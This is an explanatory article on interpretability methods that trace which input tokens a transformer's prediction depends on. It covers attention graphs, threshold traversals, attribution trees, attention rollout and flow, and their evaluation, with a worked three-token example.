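# Tracing what a token depends on through the attention graph of a transformer

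## Attention weights, residual connections and the graph they form

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in many stacked layers. At each layer, the internal representation of a word can take in information from the representations of other words. By the last layer, the representation that produces the next word may depend on any earlier word, either directly or through words in between. Researchers trace these dependencies by drawing the network as a graph, with a node for each word at each layer and a link wherever one node takes in information from another, and then following the links.

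The graph's practical use is attribution. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) gives the example of an auditor who wants to know which facts from a set of retrieved documents a system actually used to answer a question. The graph is attractive for this because the model already computes the weights on the links every time it runs. It is less clear what a link shows, and much of the research tests whether tokens that look connected on the graph really affect one another.

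### Inside a layer

A model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each one, its embedding. Every layer then updates the vector at every position. The vector at a token's position after a given layer is the token's *state* at that layer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Each state in that network had 512 numbers, and the network had one stack of six layers for the input sentence and another for the output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes text generators with a single stack, usually a much deeper one. The Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models that Jin and colleagues studied have 28 or 36 layers.

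Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block consists of several *heads* (eight in the original design) that run in parallel on the same states. Each head has its own learned matrices, which turn every state into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, the head compares the query of i with the key of each token j that i may draw on, and computes a score:

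sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Here d is the length of the key vectors. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into shares:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These shares, called *attention weights*, are always positive and sum to 1 for each token being updated. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through an output matrix that restores the full length of a state. Token i is the *reader* and token j is the *source*. "Reading" is shorthand for taking a weighted share of another token's value vector.

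The original transformer paper concatenates the heads' outputs and multiplies the result by one large matrix, which makes the heads look entangled. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that this is equivalent to a sum of one term per head. It also pointed out that each head does two separable jobs. Queries and keys determine which tokens a given token draws on, which is all that attention weights record, while the value and output matrices determine what information is passed between them.

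What the heads produce does not replace the reader's old state. The layer adds it on top, through the *residual connection*:

state of i after attention = old state of i + Σ aᵢⱼ · f(xⱼ)

The sum runs over all heads and all sources, xⱼ is the source's state, and f applies a head's value and output matrices together. Each term is one source's *contribution* to the reader through one head. Next, the feed-forward block, a small network, transforms each token's state separately and again adds the result to that state, so it moves no information between positions. Models also rescale the states before or after each block, but people who draw these graphs mostly ignore this step or fold it into the neighbouring matrices.

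Models that generate text are trained to predict each token from the tokens before it, which would be pointless if a token could read later ones. The *causal mask* prevents this by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight exactly zero. Each token can then read only itself and earlier tokens. Some models have no causal mask, such as BERT, an older model often used to classify sentences, which lets every token read every other. In a text generator, the final state of the last token yields the probabilities for the next one, so most tracing starts from that state.

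### From weights to links

Tokens exchange information only through attention, so the attention weights supply all the links between different tokens. In the standard construction, which Jin and colleagues use, each node is a pair (layer, position), with layer 0 for the embeddings. A link runs from token j at one layer to token i at the next, for every j up to and including i. Links run only from one layer to the next, so the graph has no loops, and every path from an embedding to a final state has as many links as the model has layers.

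Arrows here run from source to reader, the direction in which information moves. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same convention, but *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) draws arrows from the later layer to the earlier one, making the final state the source and the input tokens the destination. A paper's text can be harder to follow than its figures. For example, *Attention Flows* (DeRose, Wang and Berger, 2020) describes a link as the influence of one token on another, then a few lines later calls the influencing token the dependent one. Anyone comparing results from two papers should first check which way each paper's arrows run.

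The researcher also has several choices to make, starting with how to treat the heads. Abnar and Zuidema average the weights over all heads in a layer for simplicity, which leaves one link per pair of tokens. Averaging can hide a specialised head. If one head out of 32 gives a source a weight of 0.96 and the others give it almost nothing, the average is about 0.03. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Attention as a Routing Graph*, keep the heads separate because the behaviour they study (continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text) depends on particular heads. Their graph also has one node per token position, and each link is labelled with its layer and head. This keeps the graph compact, but a path is possible only if the labels along it come in the right order, which layered nodes ensure automatically.

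A second decision is how to handle weak links. Softmax never produces a zero, so, as Wu and colleagues stress, it cannot fully disconnect any link that the mask allows. A narrower mask can remove links, for example by limiting each token to a fixed number of predecessors. With an ordinary causal mask, every prompt of 100 tokens has the same links, and only the weights differ. One can keep all the links and use the weights to distinguish strong from weak, or drop the links that fall below a threshold. DeRose and colleagues, whose tool displays BERT's attention to an analyst, draw a link when the weight in at least one head exceeds a cutoff that the analyst can adjust, or restrict the graph to heads that the analyst picks. Their "at least one head" rule would keep the specialised head from the example above. It also admits links that only one head out of twelve supports, so the graph depends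 a good deal on the cutoff.

Then there is the residual connection. The weights do not include it, yet it carries each token's old state forward whole. Abnar and Zuidema add it with a short derivation. If a layer computes the old states plus W times the old states, where W is the matrix of attention weights, then it multiplies them by W + I, where I is the identity matrix, which links every token to itself with weight 1. Rescaling so that each row again sums to 1 gives

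0.5 W + 0.5 I

so that half of every reader's intake comes from its own previous state through a *residual link*, and attention supplies the other half. Jin and colleagues use the same mixture. The even split is a convention that nobody measured. It would be accurate if the value and output matrices left the states unchanged, which they do not, and it takes no account of the feed-forward block. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, avoid the assumption with a fuller graph. They give each token one node after the attention block and another after the feed-forward block, draw the residual and feed-forward links separately, and estimate the importance of each link from the vectors themselves. DeRose and colleagues leave residual links out altogether.

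Even a modest prompt produces a graph too large to inspect by eye. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) gives a count of 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 links for a prompt of 100 tokens in a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer. The mask allows 5,050 pairs of reader and source, so 32 heads produce 161,600 links in each of the first 31 layers. The last layer adds only 3,200, because only the final token matters there for the prediction. Residual and feed-forward links make up the remaining 9,303, or about 0.2 per cent of the total. Averaging the heads would cut the attention links to roughly 157,000, which helps explain why researchers do it despite what it hides. The same paper found that about a thousandth of the links in the full graph can be enough to recover a model's top prediction.

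Some recent models compute softmax attention weights in only some of their layers. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) describes a growing practice of combining recurrent layers, which process a text through a running summary, with occasional layers of ordinary attention. Linear attention, one type of recurrent layer, replaces interactions between pairs of tokens with a fixed-size summary, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). A model in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) has 24 layers, of which 18 use linear attention and 6 use softmax. The construction above yields links only for the six softmax layers, so tracing dependence through the other 18 requires another way to determine what passed between tokens.

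### A graph with three tokens

A very small case shows how these choices interact. Take a text of three tokens, A, B and C, in that order, and a model with two layers, a causal mask and one head per layer. Suppose the attention weights are these:

| Reader | Layer 1: from A | from B | from C | Layer 2: from A | from B | from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | – | – | 1 | – | – |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | – | 0.3 | 0.7 | – |
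| C | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

A dash marks a pair that the mask rules out. A0 is the embedding of A, A1 is its state after layer 1 and A2 is its state after layer 2, and likewise for B and C. The model predicts the next token from C2.

A could affect that prediction directly or through B. C attends directly to A in both layers, but with weights of only 0.05 and 0.1, so someone who looked at C's weights one layer at a time would probably dismiss A. The route through B has larger weights: B attends to A with a weight of 0.6 in layer 1, and C attends to B with a weight of 0.7 in layer 2. By layer 2, B's state already includes material from A, so the 0.7 applies to a mixture and doesn't show how much of it came from each token. In a deep model, nearly every weight above the first layer applies to such a mixture, which is the main reason for building a graph.

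Adding residual links with the half-and-half mixture changes the weights of the links into C2 from 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 to 0.05, 0.35 and 0.6, so C's strongest link now comes from C itself instead of B. A threshold can distort the graph more. Keeping only raw weights above 0.25, with no residual links, leaves one link into C2, from B1, whose own links lead back to A0 and B0. The graph then has no path from C's embedding to C's final state, although the residual connection carries the embedding there.

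### Three claims about a link

The weakest claim about the link from B1 to C2, which has a weight of 0.7, is that it exists. In a graph without a threshold, this claim is almost uninformative, because the mask guarantees the link for any text. In a graph with a threshold, it means that the weight passed a cutoff somebody chose.

Saying that the link carries something is a stronger claim. Whether it is true depends on the contribution, which is the weight multiplied by the transformed state of the source. Ferrando and colleagues note that a weight by itself does not reflect the size of the vector it multiplies. If the head's matrices shrink B's state to nearly nothing, B contributes almost nothing even with a weight of 70 per cent.

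People usually want to know whether the output would change without a link, which is the link's *influence*. A link can make a large contribution but have little influence, because C might get the same information directly from A, or the model might not use what B supplied. A small contribution can still change the output when two candidate words are nearly tied. The states and weights from a single run are enough to calculate a link's contribution, but its influence depends on what would have happened without it. The direct way to measure influence is therefore an *intervention*, which means changing something inside the model or in its input and observing the effect.

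*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two kinds of intervention on a model's internals that recur in this research. *Ablation* replaces a chosen part of the computation, such as a state, a head's output or a single link, with zeros or an average value and measures the change in the output. *Activation patching* replaces it with the values the same part had when the model ran on a different prompt. (Heimersheim and Nanda call that prompt the "source", which is unrelated to the source of a link.) Their example is a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Ablating a state removes everything it held, including that the sentence is in English, whereas patching in the state from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but leaves the language and form of the sentence unchanged.

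## Walking the graph backward and forward from a token

An intervention requires running the model again for each change, so it helps to choose beforehand which tokens and links to change. The simplest way to choose them is to follow the links in the graph. *Backward traversal* starts from one node, usually the final state behind a prediction, and collects the nodes that fed into it, then the nodes that fed into those, and so on down to the embeddings. *Forward traversal* starts from a lower node and collects the later nodes it fed into, directly or through others. Both treat a link as either present or absent, ignoring how far its weight is above the threshold.

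### The two procedures

Backward traversal takes the attention weights from one run of the model, a threshold and a starting node, and works as follows:

1. Delete every attention link whose weight does not exceed the threshold. Keep all the residual links.
2. Begin with a set that contains only the starting node.
3. From each node in the set, follow the remaining links back to the layer below. The nodes at the other end form the next set.
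4. Repeat step 3 with the new set until it consists of embeddings.

Forward traversal follows links up to the layer above instead, and stops at the last layer.

In the three-token example, take a threshold of 0.25 on the raw attention weights. Two links into C2 remain: the attention link from B1, with a weight of 0.7, and the residual link from C1. B1 drew on A0 (0.6) and B0 (0.4), and C1 only on C0. All three embeddings are therefore in the backward set of C2, but the set alone doesn't show how A got there. For that, run a forward traversal from A0 as well and compare the two layer by layer:

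| Layer | Backward from C2 | Forward from A0 | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | C | A, B, C | C |
| 1 | B, C | A, B | B |
| 0 | A, B, C | A | A |

The overlap is the route A0 → B1 → C2, so at this threshold C depends on A only through B. The method works for any two nodes. A node in both sets can be reached from A0 and can reach C2, so it lies on a route between them, and every node on such a route is in both sets. The sets must be compared layer by layer. A0's forward set contains C only at layer 2, so treating all of C's states as one node would wrongly put C0 and C1 on the route.

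Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the link from A0 to B1, which has weight 0.6, and A drops out of C2's backward set entirely, even though the model and the text are the same. Lowering the threshold below 0.1 adds a direct link from A1 to C2. The statement that C depends on A only through B therefore holds only for thresholds from 0.1 to just under 0.6. A route vanishes when the threshold reaches the weight of its weakest attention link, so reporting that weight along with the route would be informative.

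Leaving out the residual links distorts the result more at the higher threshold. The only link into C2 then comes from B1, no link into B1 exceeds 0.65, and the traversal stops before it reaches any embedding, which would imply that the prediction depends on none of the input. The problem is worse in deeper networks, because every path needs an above-threshold attention link in every layer, even where a token merely keeps its state. Jin and colleagues searched for the strongest single route from the token that held an answer to the final position. In 94 to 100 per cent of prompts, that route moved between positions in only one layer. Without residual links, the graph would contain such a route only if the tokens on it also gave themselves large attention weights in every other layer.

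### What the threshold keeps and hides

Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so a traversal without a threshold reaches every permitted token in one step and only reproduces the mask. The traversal needs a threshold for its result to depend on the text.

It also limits how many links remain. A reader's weights in one head sum to 1, so if k sources each have a weight above the threshold τ, then kτ < 1 and

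k < 1/τ

At a threshold of τ = 0.25, a reading token keeps at most three sources per head. If a link counts whenever any of h heads supports it, the token has fewer than h/τ sources in each layer, or at most 36 with 12 heads. If each head's links are counted separately, a text of n tokens has fewer than nLh/τ links in a model with L layers. For 100 tokens and 12 layers of 12 heads, that is at most 43,200 links, out of 1,440,000 possible links in a model without a causal mask.

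The bound weakens over a traversal because it compounds with each layer. Each of the 36 sources can have 36 sources of its own, which makes 1,296 after two layers, far more than the 100 tokens available. Real traces grow more slowly because different heads and readers often share sources, but the threshold alone doesn't guarantee this. Forward traversal has no such bound, even for one layer. Only the weights a reader assigns have to sum to 1, so every reader could assign the same source a weight above the threshold, and a forward set can grow from one token to the whole text in a single step.

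A fixed threshold also becomes stricter as the text gets longer. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) stress in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* that adding a token always lowers the softmax weights of the existing tokens. Suppose one source token's score is 3 higher than every other token's. Its weight is 0.51 in a text of 20 tokens and 0.09 in a text of 200, so a threshold of 0.25 keeps the link in the short text and deletes it in the long one.

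How much do the deleted links matter? Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance*, answer this exactly for one head that keeps its strongest links and rescales their weights to sum to 1. If the discarded links held a share t of the weight, the full output was (1 − t) times the average value vector of the kept sources plus t times the average of the discarded ones. The new output is the kept average alone. The error is therefore

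t × (distance between the two averages)

Discarding weak links loses little information when their sources resemble the ones that remain, but it loses a lot when many of those sources hold something different. In BERT, keeping the 16 strongest links left out an average of 16 per cent of the weight in texts of 128 tokens and 26 per cent in texts of 512. A head needed about 206 links to retain 99 per cent of the weight at 512 tokens.

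Heads differ greatly in how many links they need to retain most of their weight. In paragraphs averaging 15 tokens, Tzachristas and colleagues found a head in the third layer that needed about one link to retain 99 per cent of its weight, and one in the first layer that needed nearly all of them. A threshold can discard much of the contribution from heads like the second. If a head spreads its weight evenly over 100 tokens, each link has a weight of 0.01, so a threshold of 0.05 removes every link, although the head still adds an average of the whole text to the attending token's state.

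There may be no natural place to put the cutoff. In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) traced backward from the final output in 13 language models, using a variant of Ferrando and Voita's method that scores links by the vectors they carry. They then ran each model with all other links set to zero. Across 15 thresholds and 5,000 short passages, the error in the output probabilities fell roughly in a straight line as the trace grew, with no sudden improvement that would mark a small trace as sufficient. The smallest traces, which kept only the highest-scoring links, reproduced the output very poorly. In one model with 7 billion parameters, traces averaging 30 per cent of the links recovered at least the top prediction. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* recovered top predictions from far fewer links, but matching the full set of probabilities takes many more.

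The problem goes away in models whose attention weights can be exactly zero. Vasylenko and colleagues replace softmax with entmax, a function that gives low-scoring tokens a weight of zero. If each token then attends to at most s tokens, the number of paths through L layers grows like s to the power L, instead of n to the power L. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, train existing models further with an on-off gate on every attention link and a penalty for each open gate. The small language model GPT-2 kept 0.22 per cent of its attention links, and its prediction loss rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50. The larger OLMo-7B kept 0.44 per cent, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. In such a model, a missing link carries no information. But the trace describes the retrained model, which may pass information along different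 routes from the original.

### Inspecting traces in BERT

DeRose and colleagues give the most detailed example of what people can learn from looking at these traces, using a version of BERT with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer. BERT adds a reserved classification token to the start of every input, and a small classifier uses only that token's final state. They compared the model as originally trained on general text with copies *fine-tuned* (trained further) on three tasks. The tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another, whether a sentence answers a question, and whether two sentences mean the same thing. The fine-tuned models reached accuracies of 68.6, 91 and 86.5 per cent, respectively.

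Each trace starts from the classification token in the last layer and works backward. The display puts that token in the centre and each earlier layer in a ring around it, and 12 small marks beside every word represent the heads. The default rule is "at least one head". Picking a single head at one layer restricts the links there but leaves all the heads active at other layers. DeRose and colleagues report that each ring has at most five to ten more tokens than the one inside it. Adding even five tokens at each of eleven steps would give 55, more than some of their example pairs contain, so the outer rings may include most of the input and do little to narrow down which words matter.

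When the user points at a word, the tool runs both traversals at once and highlights the later tokens that depend on it and the earlier tokens it depends on. Selecting two words in different layers highlights the tokens and heads on the routes between them. In one example, the routes from "demonstrate" to "light" passed through the phrase "wireless power transmission", and all three words used the same heads.

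When a user selects several words in one layer, the tool keeps only what their traces share at each layer before continuing to the next. This is stricter than comparing complete traces. In the three-token graph at a threshold of 0.25, A2 drew on A1, while C2 drew on B1 and C1. They share nothing at layer 1, so the search would stop there, even though both lead back to A0. An empty result therefore doesn't mean that the selected words have no common source.

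The tool also gives each word an influence score. For every layer, it counts the heads through which tokens already in the trace attend to that word. It then halves the count for each layer further from the output and averages over the layers:

I = (c₁₂ + 0.5 c₁₁ + 0.25 c₁₀ + …) / number of layers counted

With four heads at layer 12, six at layer 11 and eight at layer 10, the score is (4 + 3 + 2) / 3 = 3. DeRose and colleagues found that other decay rates left comparisons between models unchanged. They cap the displayed score at 5 because some tokens, such as punctuation, are linked to many others. These high scores are a reason to doubt the name "influence", because the score counts links but ignores their weights and how strongly the tokens in between connect to the output. *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis* (2020) describes a backward trace that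 instead passes a score down from layer to layer until each input word has a total.

In one sentence pair, a family "will receive" the proceeds of a sale in the first sentence, and the proceeds "go to" them in the second. Tracing from "receive" up to "go", DeRose and colleagues saw the fine-tuned model's attention cross into the second sentence and then gather "family" and the family's name. Heads in the original model attended to the same phrase, but none lay on this route. In a question-answering example, the answer "more than 50%" drew on "what" in the layer below and on the rest of the question in the layer below that. They saw this pattern in many correct question-answer pairs, with the question word linking the two sentences. When two sentences were not paraphrases, the fine-tuned model attended to the phrases that distinguished them, but the original model did not.

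These observations are sound as comparisons, since both models processed the same words and the tool drew them in the same way. They also suggest experiments. If "what" is a bridge, cutting its links to the answer should make the classifier less certain. DeRose and colleagues did not try this, so the example doesn't show whether "what" affected the decision at all. The entailment model is wrong on almost a third of cases, and a plausible route through the right words doesn't prove that the model used them. The tool also doesn't summarise many examples at once, as DeRose and colleagues acknowledge, so it is hard to know how typical the published ones are.

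They also propose rules for interpreting paths. Where there is no path, they consider influence unlikely. Where there is one long path, they expect influence to be minimal, because a token's identity probably fades on the way. Several paths are "strong evidence of influence". These rules need testing, and there are reasons to doubt each of them. A threshold of 0.65 removes the path from A to C in the three-token graph, although the weights are unchanged. They concluded from their own paraphrase example that tokens keep their identity in deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with the rule about long paths. A causal mask gives early tokens more paths regardless of content. With all links kept, A0 has three paths to C2, B0 has two and C0 has one, and Jin and colleagues found that scores that add up many routes mostly track position. BERT has no causal mask, so its path counts don't have this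 problem, but the rule about several paths is risky in text generators.

The user feedback is also inconclusive. Three academic researchers in language processing and seven crowd workers with some computer science education tried the tool and answered a survey. The researchers liked it, though one found the central display rather complex. All the crowd workers thought the fine-tuned model attended better to relevant details, but they knew which model was fine-tuned, so their expectations may have influenced their answers.

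A study of a simpler display was less encouraging. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which five medical experts each sorted 200 research articles by type of study, with words highlighted according to the attention weights in a model's last layer. Average ratings for the highlights peaked at around 3 out of 5, while the model's predicted probability was rated above 4. The ratings depended partly on how the weights were drawn: for systematic reviews, shading behind the words was rated 2.58 and bars beneath them only 1.75. The study is weak evidence about multi-layer traces because it had five participants and showed a single layer of attention, but it suggests that people who need to make a decision may not find attention weights very helpful.

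### Building a tree from scored links

A trace can also use a better score than the attention weight. *Self-Attention Attribution* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2020) found that one BERT head had large weights between many words and the separator token that marks the end of a sentence, yet these links barely affected the prediction. The paper's method scales all the attention weights in a layer from zero to their actual values in 20 steps. At each step it computes the gradient, the rate at which the prediction changes as a given weight changes. A link's score is its weight times the average gradient, so a link with a large weight scores low if changing that weight hardly affects the prediction.

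Hao and colleagues then build an *attribution tree*. They add up each link's scores over the heads and, in every layer but the last, keep only links that score more than 0.4 times that layer's highest score. The top word is the one whose links to other words have the largest total score. The algorithm works down from the second-last layer, and whenever a link connects a word in the tree to a word outside it, it adds the new word. Finally, it connects the words in the tree to the classification token. The algorithm is greedy, so it adds links as it reaches them and doesn't search for the tree that best balances a high total score against few links.

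The tree is much easier to read than a full graph. For a film review that BERT classified as positive, the words "seldom has a movie so closely" gathered at "has", "the spirit of a man and his work" gathered at "spirit", and both groups led to "matched". But each word joins the tree only once, so a word that reached the output by two routes appears on only one of them, and a weaker link in a higher layer can displace a strong one in a low layer.

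Experimental evidence supports the scores. Removing the two highest-scoring heads from every layer made accuracy collapse, while keeping only those two in each layer preserved nearly 97 per cent accuracy. Choosing heads by their average attention weight instead had smaller effects. The scores in this test measured each head's effect on the correct answer, which probably raised the 97 per cent figure.

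Hao and colleagues also took the words joined by the highest-scoring links in 3,000 examples and inserted them into other texts. Adding "with" and "math" to the second sentence of a pair cut BERT's accuracy on entailment cases from 82.87 to 0.8 per cent. Words chosen using the scores therefore strongly affected the output when inserted, which is more than DeRose and colleagues' examples establish. But the experiment intervened directly only on words, not on links, so it doesn't show that the effect travelled along the routes in a tree.

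## Adding up all paths: attention rollout and attention flow

A traversal treats all links above its threshold alike. In 2020 Abnar and Zuidema proposed two methods that use the attention weights and need no threshold. Both score every input token by how much of it could have reached a chosen state over all the routes between them. *Attention rollout* multiplies the weights along each route and adds up the products. *Attention flow* treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes how much the whole network could carry from the token to the state. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists rollout as one of two attribution methods that have become standard for transformers.

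### A weight as a proportion or as a capacity

Both scores start from the graph with averaged heads and the half-and-half mixture for residual links.

Rollout takes each mixed weight as a proportion. In the three-token example, B1 has a mixed weight of 0.3 on A0, so rollout assumes that 30 per cent of B1 came from A0. C2 has a mixed weight of 0.35 on B1. By this route, then, 0.35 × 0.3, or 10.5 per cent, of C2 came from A0. Nobody has to list the routes, because multiplying the matrices sums over all of them:

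R = M_L × … × M₂ × M₁

Here M₁ is the mixed matrix of the first layer and M_L is that of the last. Each row of R corresponds to one final state and gives the share of that state attributed to each embedding. The shares in each row sum to 1.

Attention flow treats each link's weight as its capacity, the most it can carry. A route can carry no more than its lowest-capacity link, and routes that share a link share its capacity. A token's score is the largest amount that can travel from its embedding to the final state, provided no link exceeds its capacity and every node in between passes on exactly what it receives. Finding this amount is a maximum-flow problem. The classic algorithm repeatedly finds a route with spare capacity and fills it, rerouting earlier flow where that makes room for more.

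These are the routes into C2:

| Route | Mixed weights | Product (rollout) | Smallest weight (flow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 → A1 → C2 | 1, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A0 → B1 → C2 | 0.3, 0.35 | 0.105 | 0.3 |
| A0 → C1 → C2 | 0.025, 0.6 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| **Total for A** | | **0.17** | **0.375** |
| B0 → B1 → C2 | 0.7, 0.35 | 0.245 | 0.35 |
| B0 → C1 → C2 | 0.075, 0.6 | 0.045 | 0.075 |
| **Total for B** | | **0.29** | **0.425** |
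| C0 → C1 → C2 | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.6 |
| **Total for C** | | **0.54** | **0.6** |

Adding up the smallest weight on each route works here only because no two routes from the same token share a link when there are two layers. Deeper graphs need the full algorithm.

The two methods rank the tokens in the same order, but the gap between the scores of A and C is very different. Most of the difference comes from the route through B, which contributes 0.3 under flow but only 0.105 under rollout. Rollout multiplies the weights along a route, while flow uses only the smallest weight, which is the route's capacity. Over ten links of weight 0.5, the product is about 0.001 and the capacity is 0.5. Consistent with this, Abnar and Zuidema found that flow spreads its scores over a set of well-attended tokens, while rollout is more focused. The flow scores sum to 1.4 because each token's flow is calculated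 separately, with the full capacity of the network available. They can be used to compare tokens, but not as shares of a total.

Flow is much slower than rollout. For d layers and n tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give running times proportional to d·n² for rollout and d²·n⁴ for flow, so doubling the length of a text multiplies rollout's time by 4 and flow's by 16. When Jin and colleagues timed both on questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, scoring every token of a prompt took 0.1 milliseconds with rollout and about 73 seconds with flow, which has to solve a separate flow problem for each token. *FlowPrune* (2025) speeds up flow by pruning the attention graph before solving it. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) suggests cruder shortcuts, such as merging layers or treating the pieces of a word as one node.

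### What the matrices leave out

Rollout would be exact for a network whose layers only averaged states with fixed mixed weights. In such a network, changing A's embedding would move C2 by 17 per cent of the change. Jin and colleagues similarly note that influence would be linear, and equal to rollout, if attention stayed fixed. In a real model, putting a different word in A's place also changes the queries and keys, and therefore the weights. Rollout also leaves out the value and output matrices, the feed-forward blocks and the rescaling steps. For these reasons, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, treat rollout as a description of how attention spreads and decline to call it a causal explanation or a faithful attribution.

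The even split for the residual connection can decide the ranking. In the three-token example, multiplying the raw matrices without residual links gives A 0.53, B 0.31 and C 0.16, which reverses the order. Two researchers with the same weights could therefore name different tokens as the most important, depending on whether they include these links. The trace in *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis* leaves them out and also follows each head separately through the layers. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, notes that the image model DINOv2 multiplies each block's output by learned factors before adding it to the old state, so its residual share is not literally a half.

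To study a single head without assuming that heads work in isolation, Abnar and Zuidema use that head's weights in the layer of interest and combine all the heads in the layers below. They combine the lower heads because the feed-forward blocks mix what different heads have added.

Multiplying in more layers also tends to make tokens' rollout shares more alike. Each layer replaces a token's shares with a weighted average of several tokens' shares, so the largest difference between any two tokens can only shrink or stay the same. Measured as half the sum of the absolute gaps between two tokens' rows, the largest difference in the toy graph is 0.975 after one layer and 0.83 after two. Biccari and colleagues measured the same convergence in transformers trained to predict a person's age from metabolic data, with one token per variable. Once the rows are nearly identical, rollout can still rank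 the inputs overall, but it no longer shows which of them a particular token drew on.

Rollout scores may also vary little between texts. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) shows rollout for two texts in six language models, three of which generate text. The scores concentrate on a few unimportant tokens, and the two texts are hard to tell apart. Two texts are limited evidence, but if a score barely changes from one text to another, it can't explain much about a particular prediction.

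### The evidence from 2020

Abnar and Zuidema tested their scores on a grammatical task where it is clear which word ought to matter. The model sees a sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb should agree with "key" and not with the distractor "cabinets". They trained a small transformer with 6 layers, 8 heads and a classification token like BERT's, and it was right 96 per cent of the time.

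Their main yardstick was *blank-out*. They replaced one word at a time with a marker for an unknown word and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They also used input gradients, taken with respect to each word's embedding. For each sentence they then computed the Spearman correlation between these measurements and the attention scores. It compares two rankings and equals 1 when they agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The averages over 2,000 test sentences were:

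| Score | Blank-out, layer 1 | Blank-out, layer 3 | Blank-out, layer 6 | Gradients, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

At the last layer, tracing the weights back to the input clearly helps. Raw attention there applies to states that are already mixtures, and its correlation with blank-out is only 0.29. The gain is smaller when measured against gradients. Abnar and Zuidema judged flow more reliable than rollout. The middle-layer results and the gradient comparison support this, but at the last layer the two methods do about equally well against blank-out.

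In the first column, raw weights from the first layer alone reach 0.69, about the same as rollout or flow through all six layers. First-layer weights apply directly to the embeddings, so there is no mixing to undo. The experiment therefore shows that rollout and flow correct for mixing in last-layer attention, but it gives little evidence that tracing longer paths improves on first-layer weights, at least in this model.

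The drop from 0.69 to 0.32 in that column is odder. At layer 1, raw attention differs from the other two scores only in lacking the residual link. Adding the link halves the classification token's weights on all the words and adds 0.5 to its weight on itself. The words stay in the same order, so the whole drop must come from the classification token moving up the ranking. In short sentences, a change in one token's rank can have that large an effect. The results also varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations at the last layer of 0.24 for rollout and 0.39 for raw attention.

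The result was much weaker in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. On 100 examples, the last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, with standard deviations of about 0.2. Abnar and Zuidema report no blank-out test for this model. They also tested how BERT fills in a missing pronoun in two sentences, such as "Mary convinced John of [his or her] love". Flow matched the model's preference in both sentences and rollout in one, which is suggestive at best.

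Blank-out is an intervention, so the correlation of 0.71 means that words with high scores tended to be words whose removal mattered. It doesn't show whether their effect travelled along the routes in the graph, since a wrong set of links could still give the subject of the sentence the highest score. Gradients are weaker evidence, because a tiny change to an embedding doesn't correspond to any other word. Both models also lacked a causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warned that in text generators the scores would favour early tokens unless researchers normalised them. Jin and colleagues later replaced tokens in such models and confirmed that the standard versions do poorly there.

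Blank-out can also mislead, because it removes one word at a time. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, describe a case where two representations play the same critical role and the model needs only one of them. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so both score zero. They recommend the Shapley value as the standard instead, and argue that attention flow meets it.

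### The dispute over Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who worked together. Here the players are tokens, and a payoff function v assigns a number to every group of them. Let the tokens join one by one, and record how much the payoff rises when token i joins the group S that is already there:

v(S with i) − v(S)

The Shapley value of i is the average of this rise over all orders of joining. If either of two redundant tokens is enough for a payoff of 1, whichever joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

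This is the only division that meets four fairness conditions: a token that never adds anything gets zero, tokens that always add the same amount get equal values, the values sum to the full payoff, and the values from two games add up when the games are combined. But n tokens form 2ⁿ groups, over a million for a text of 20 tokens, so researchers usually have to estimate Shapley values from random orders. A score that gave the exact values quickly would be useful.

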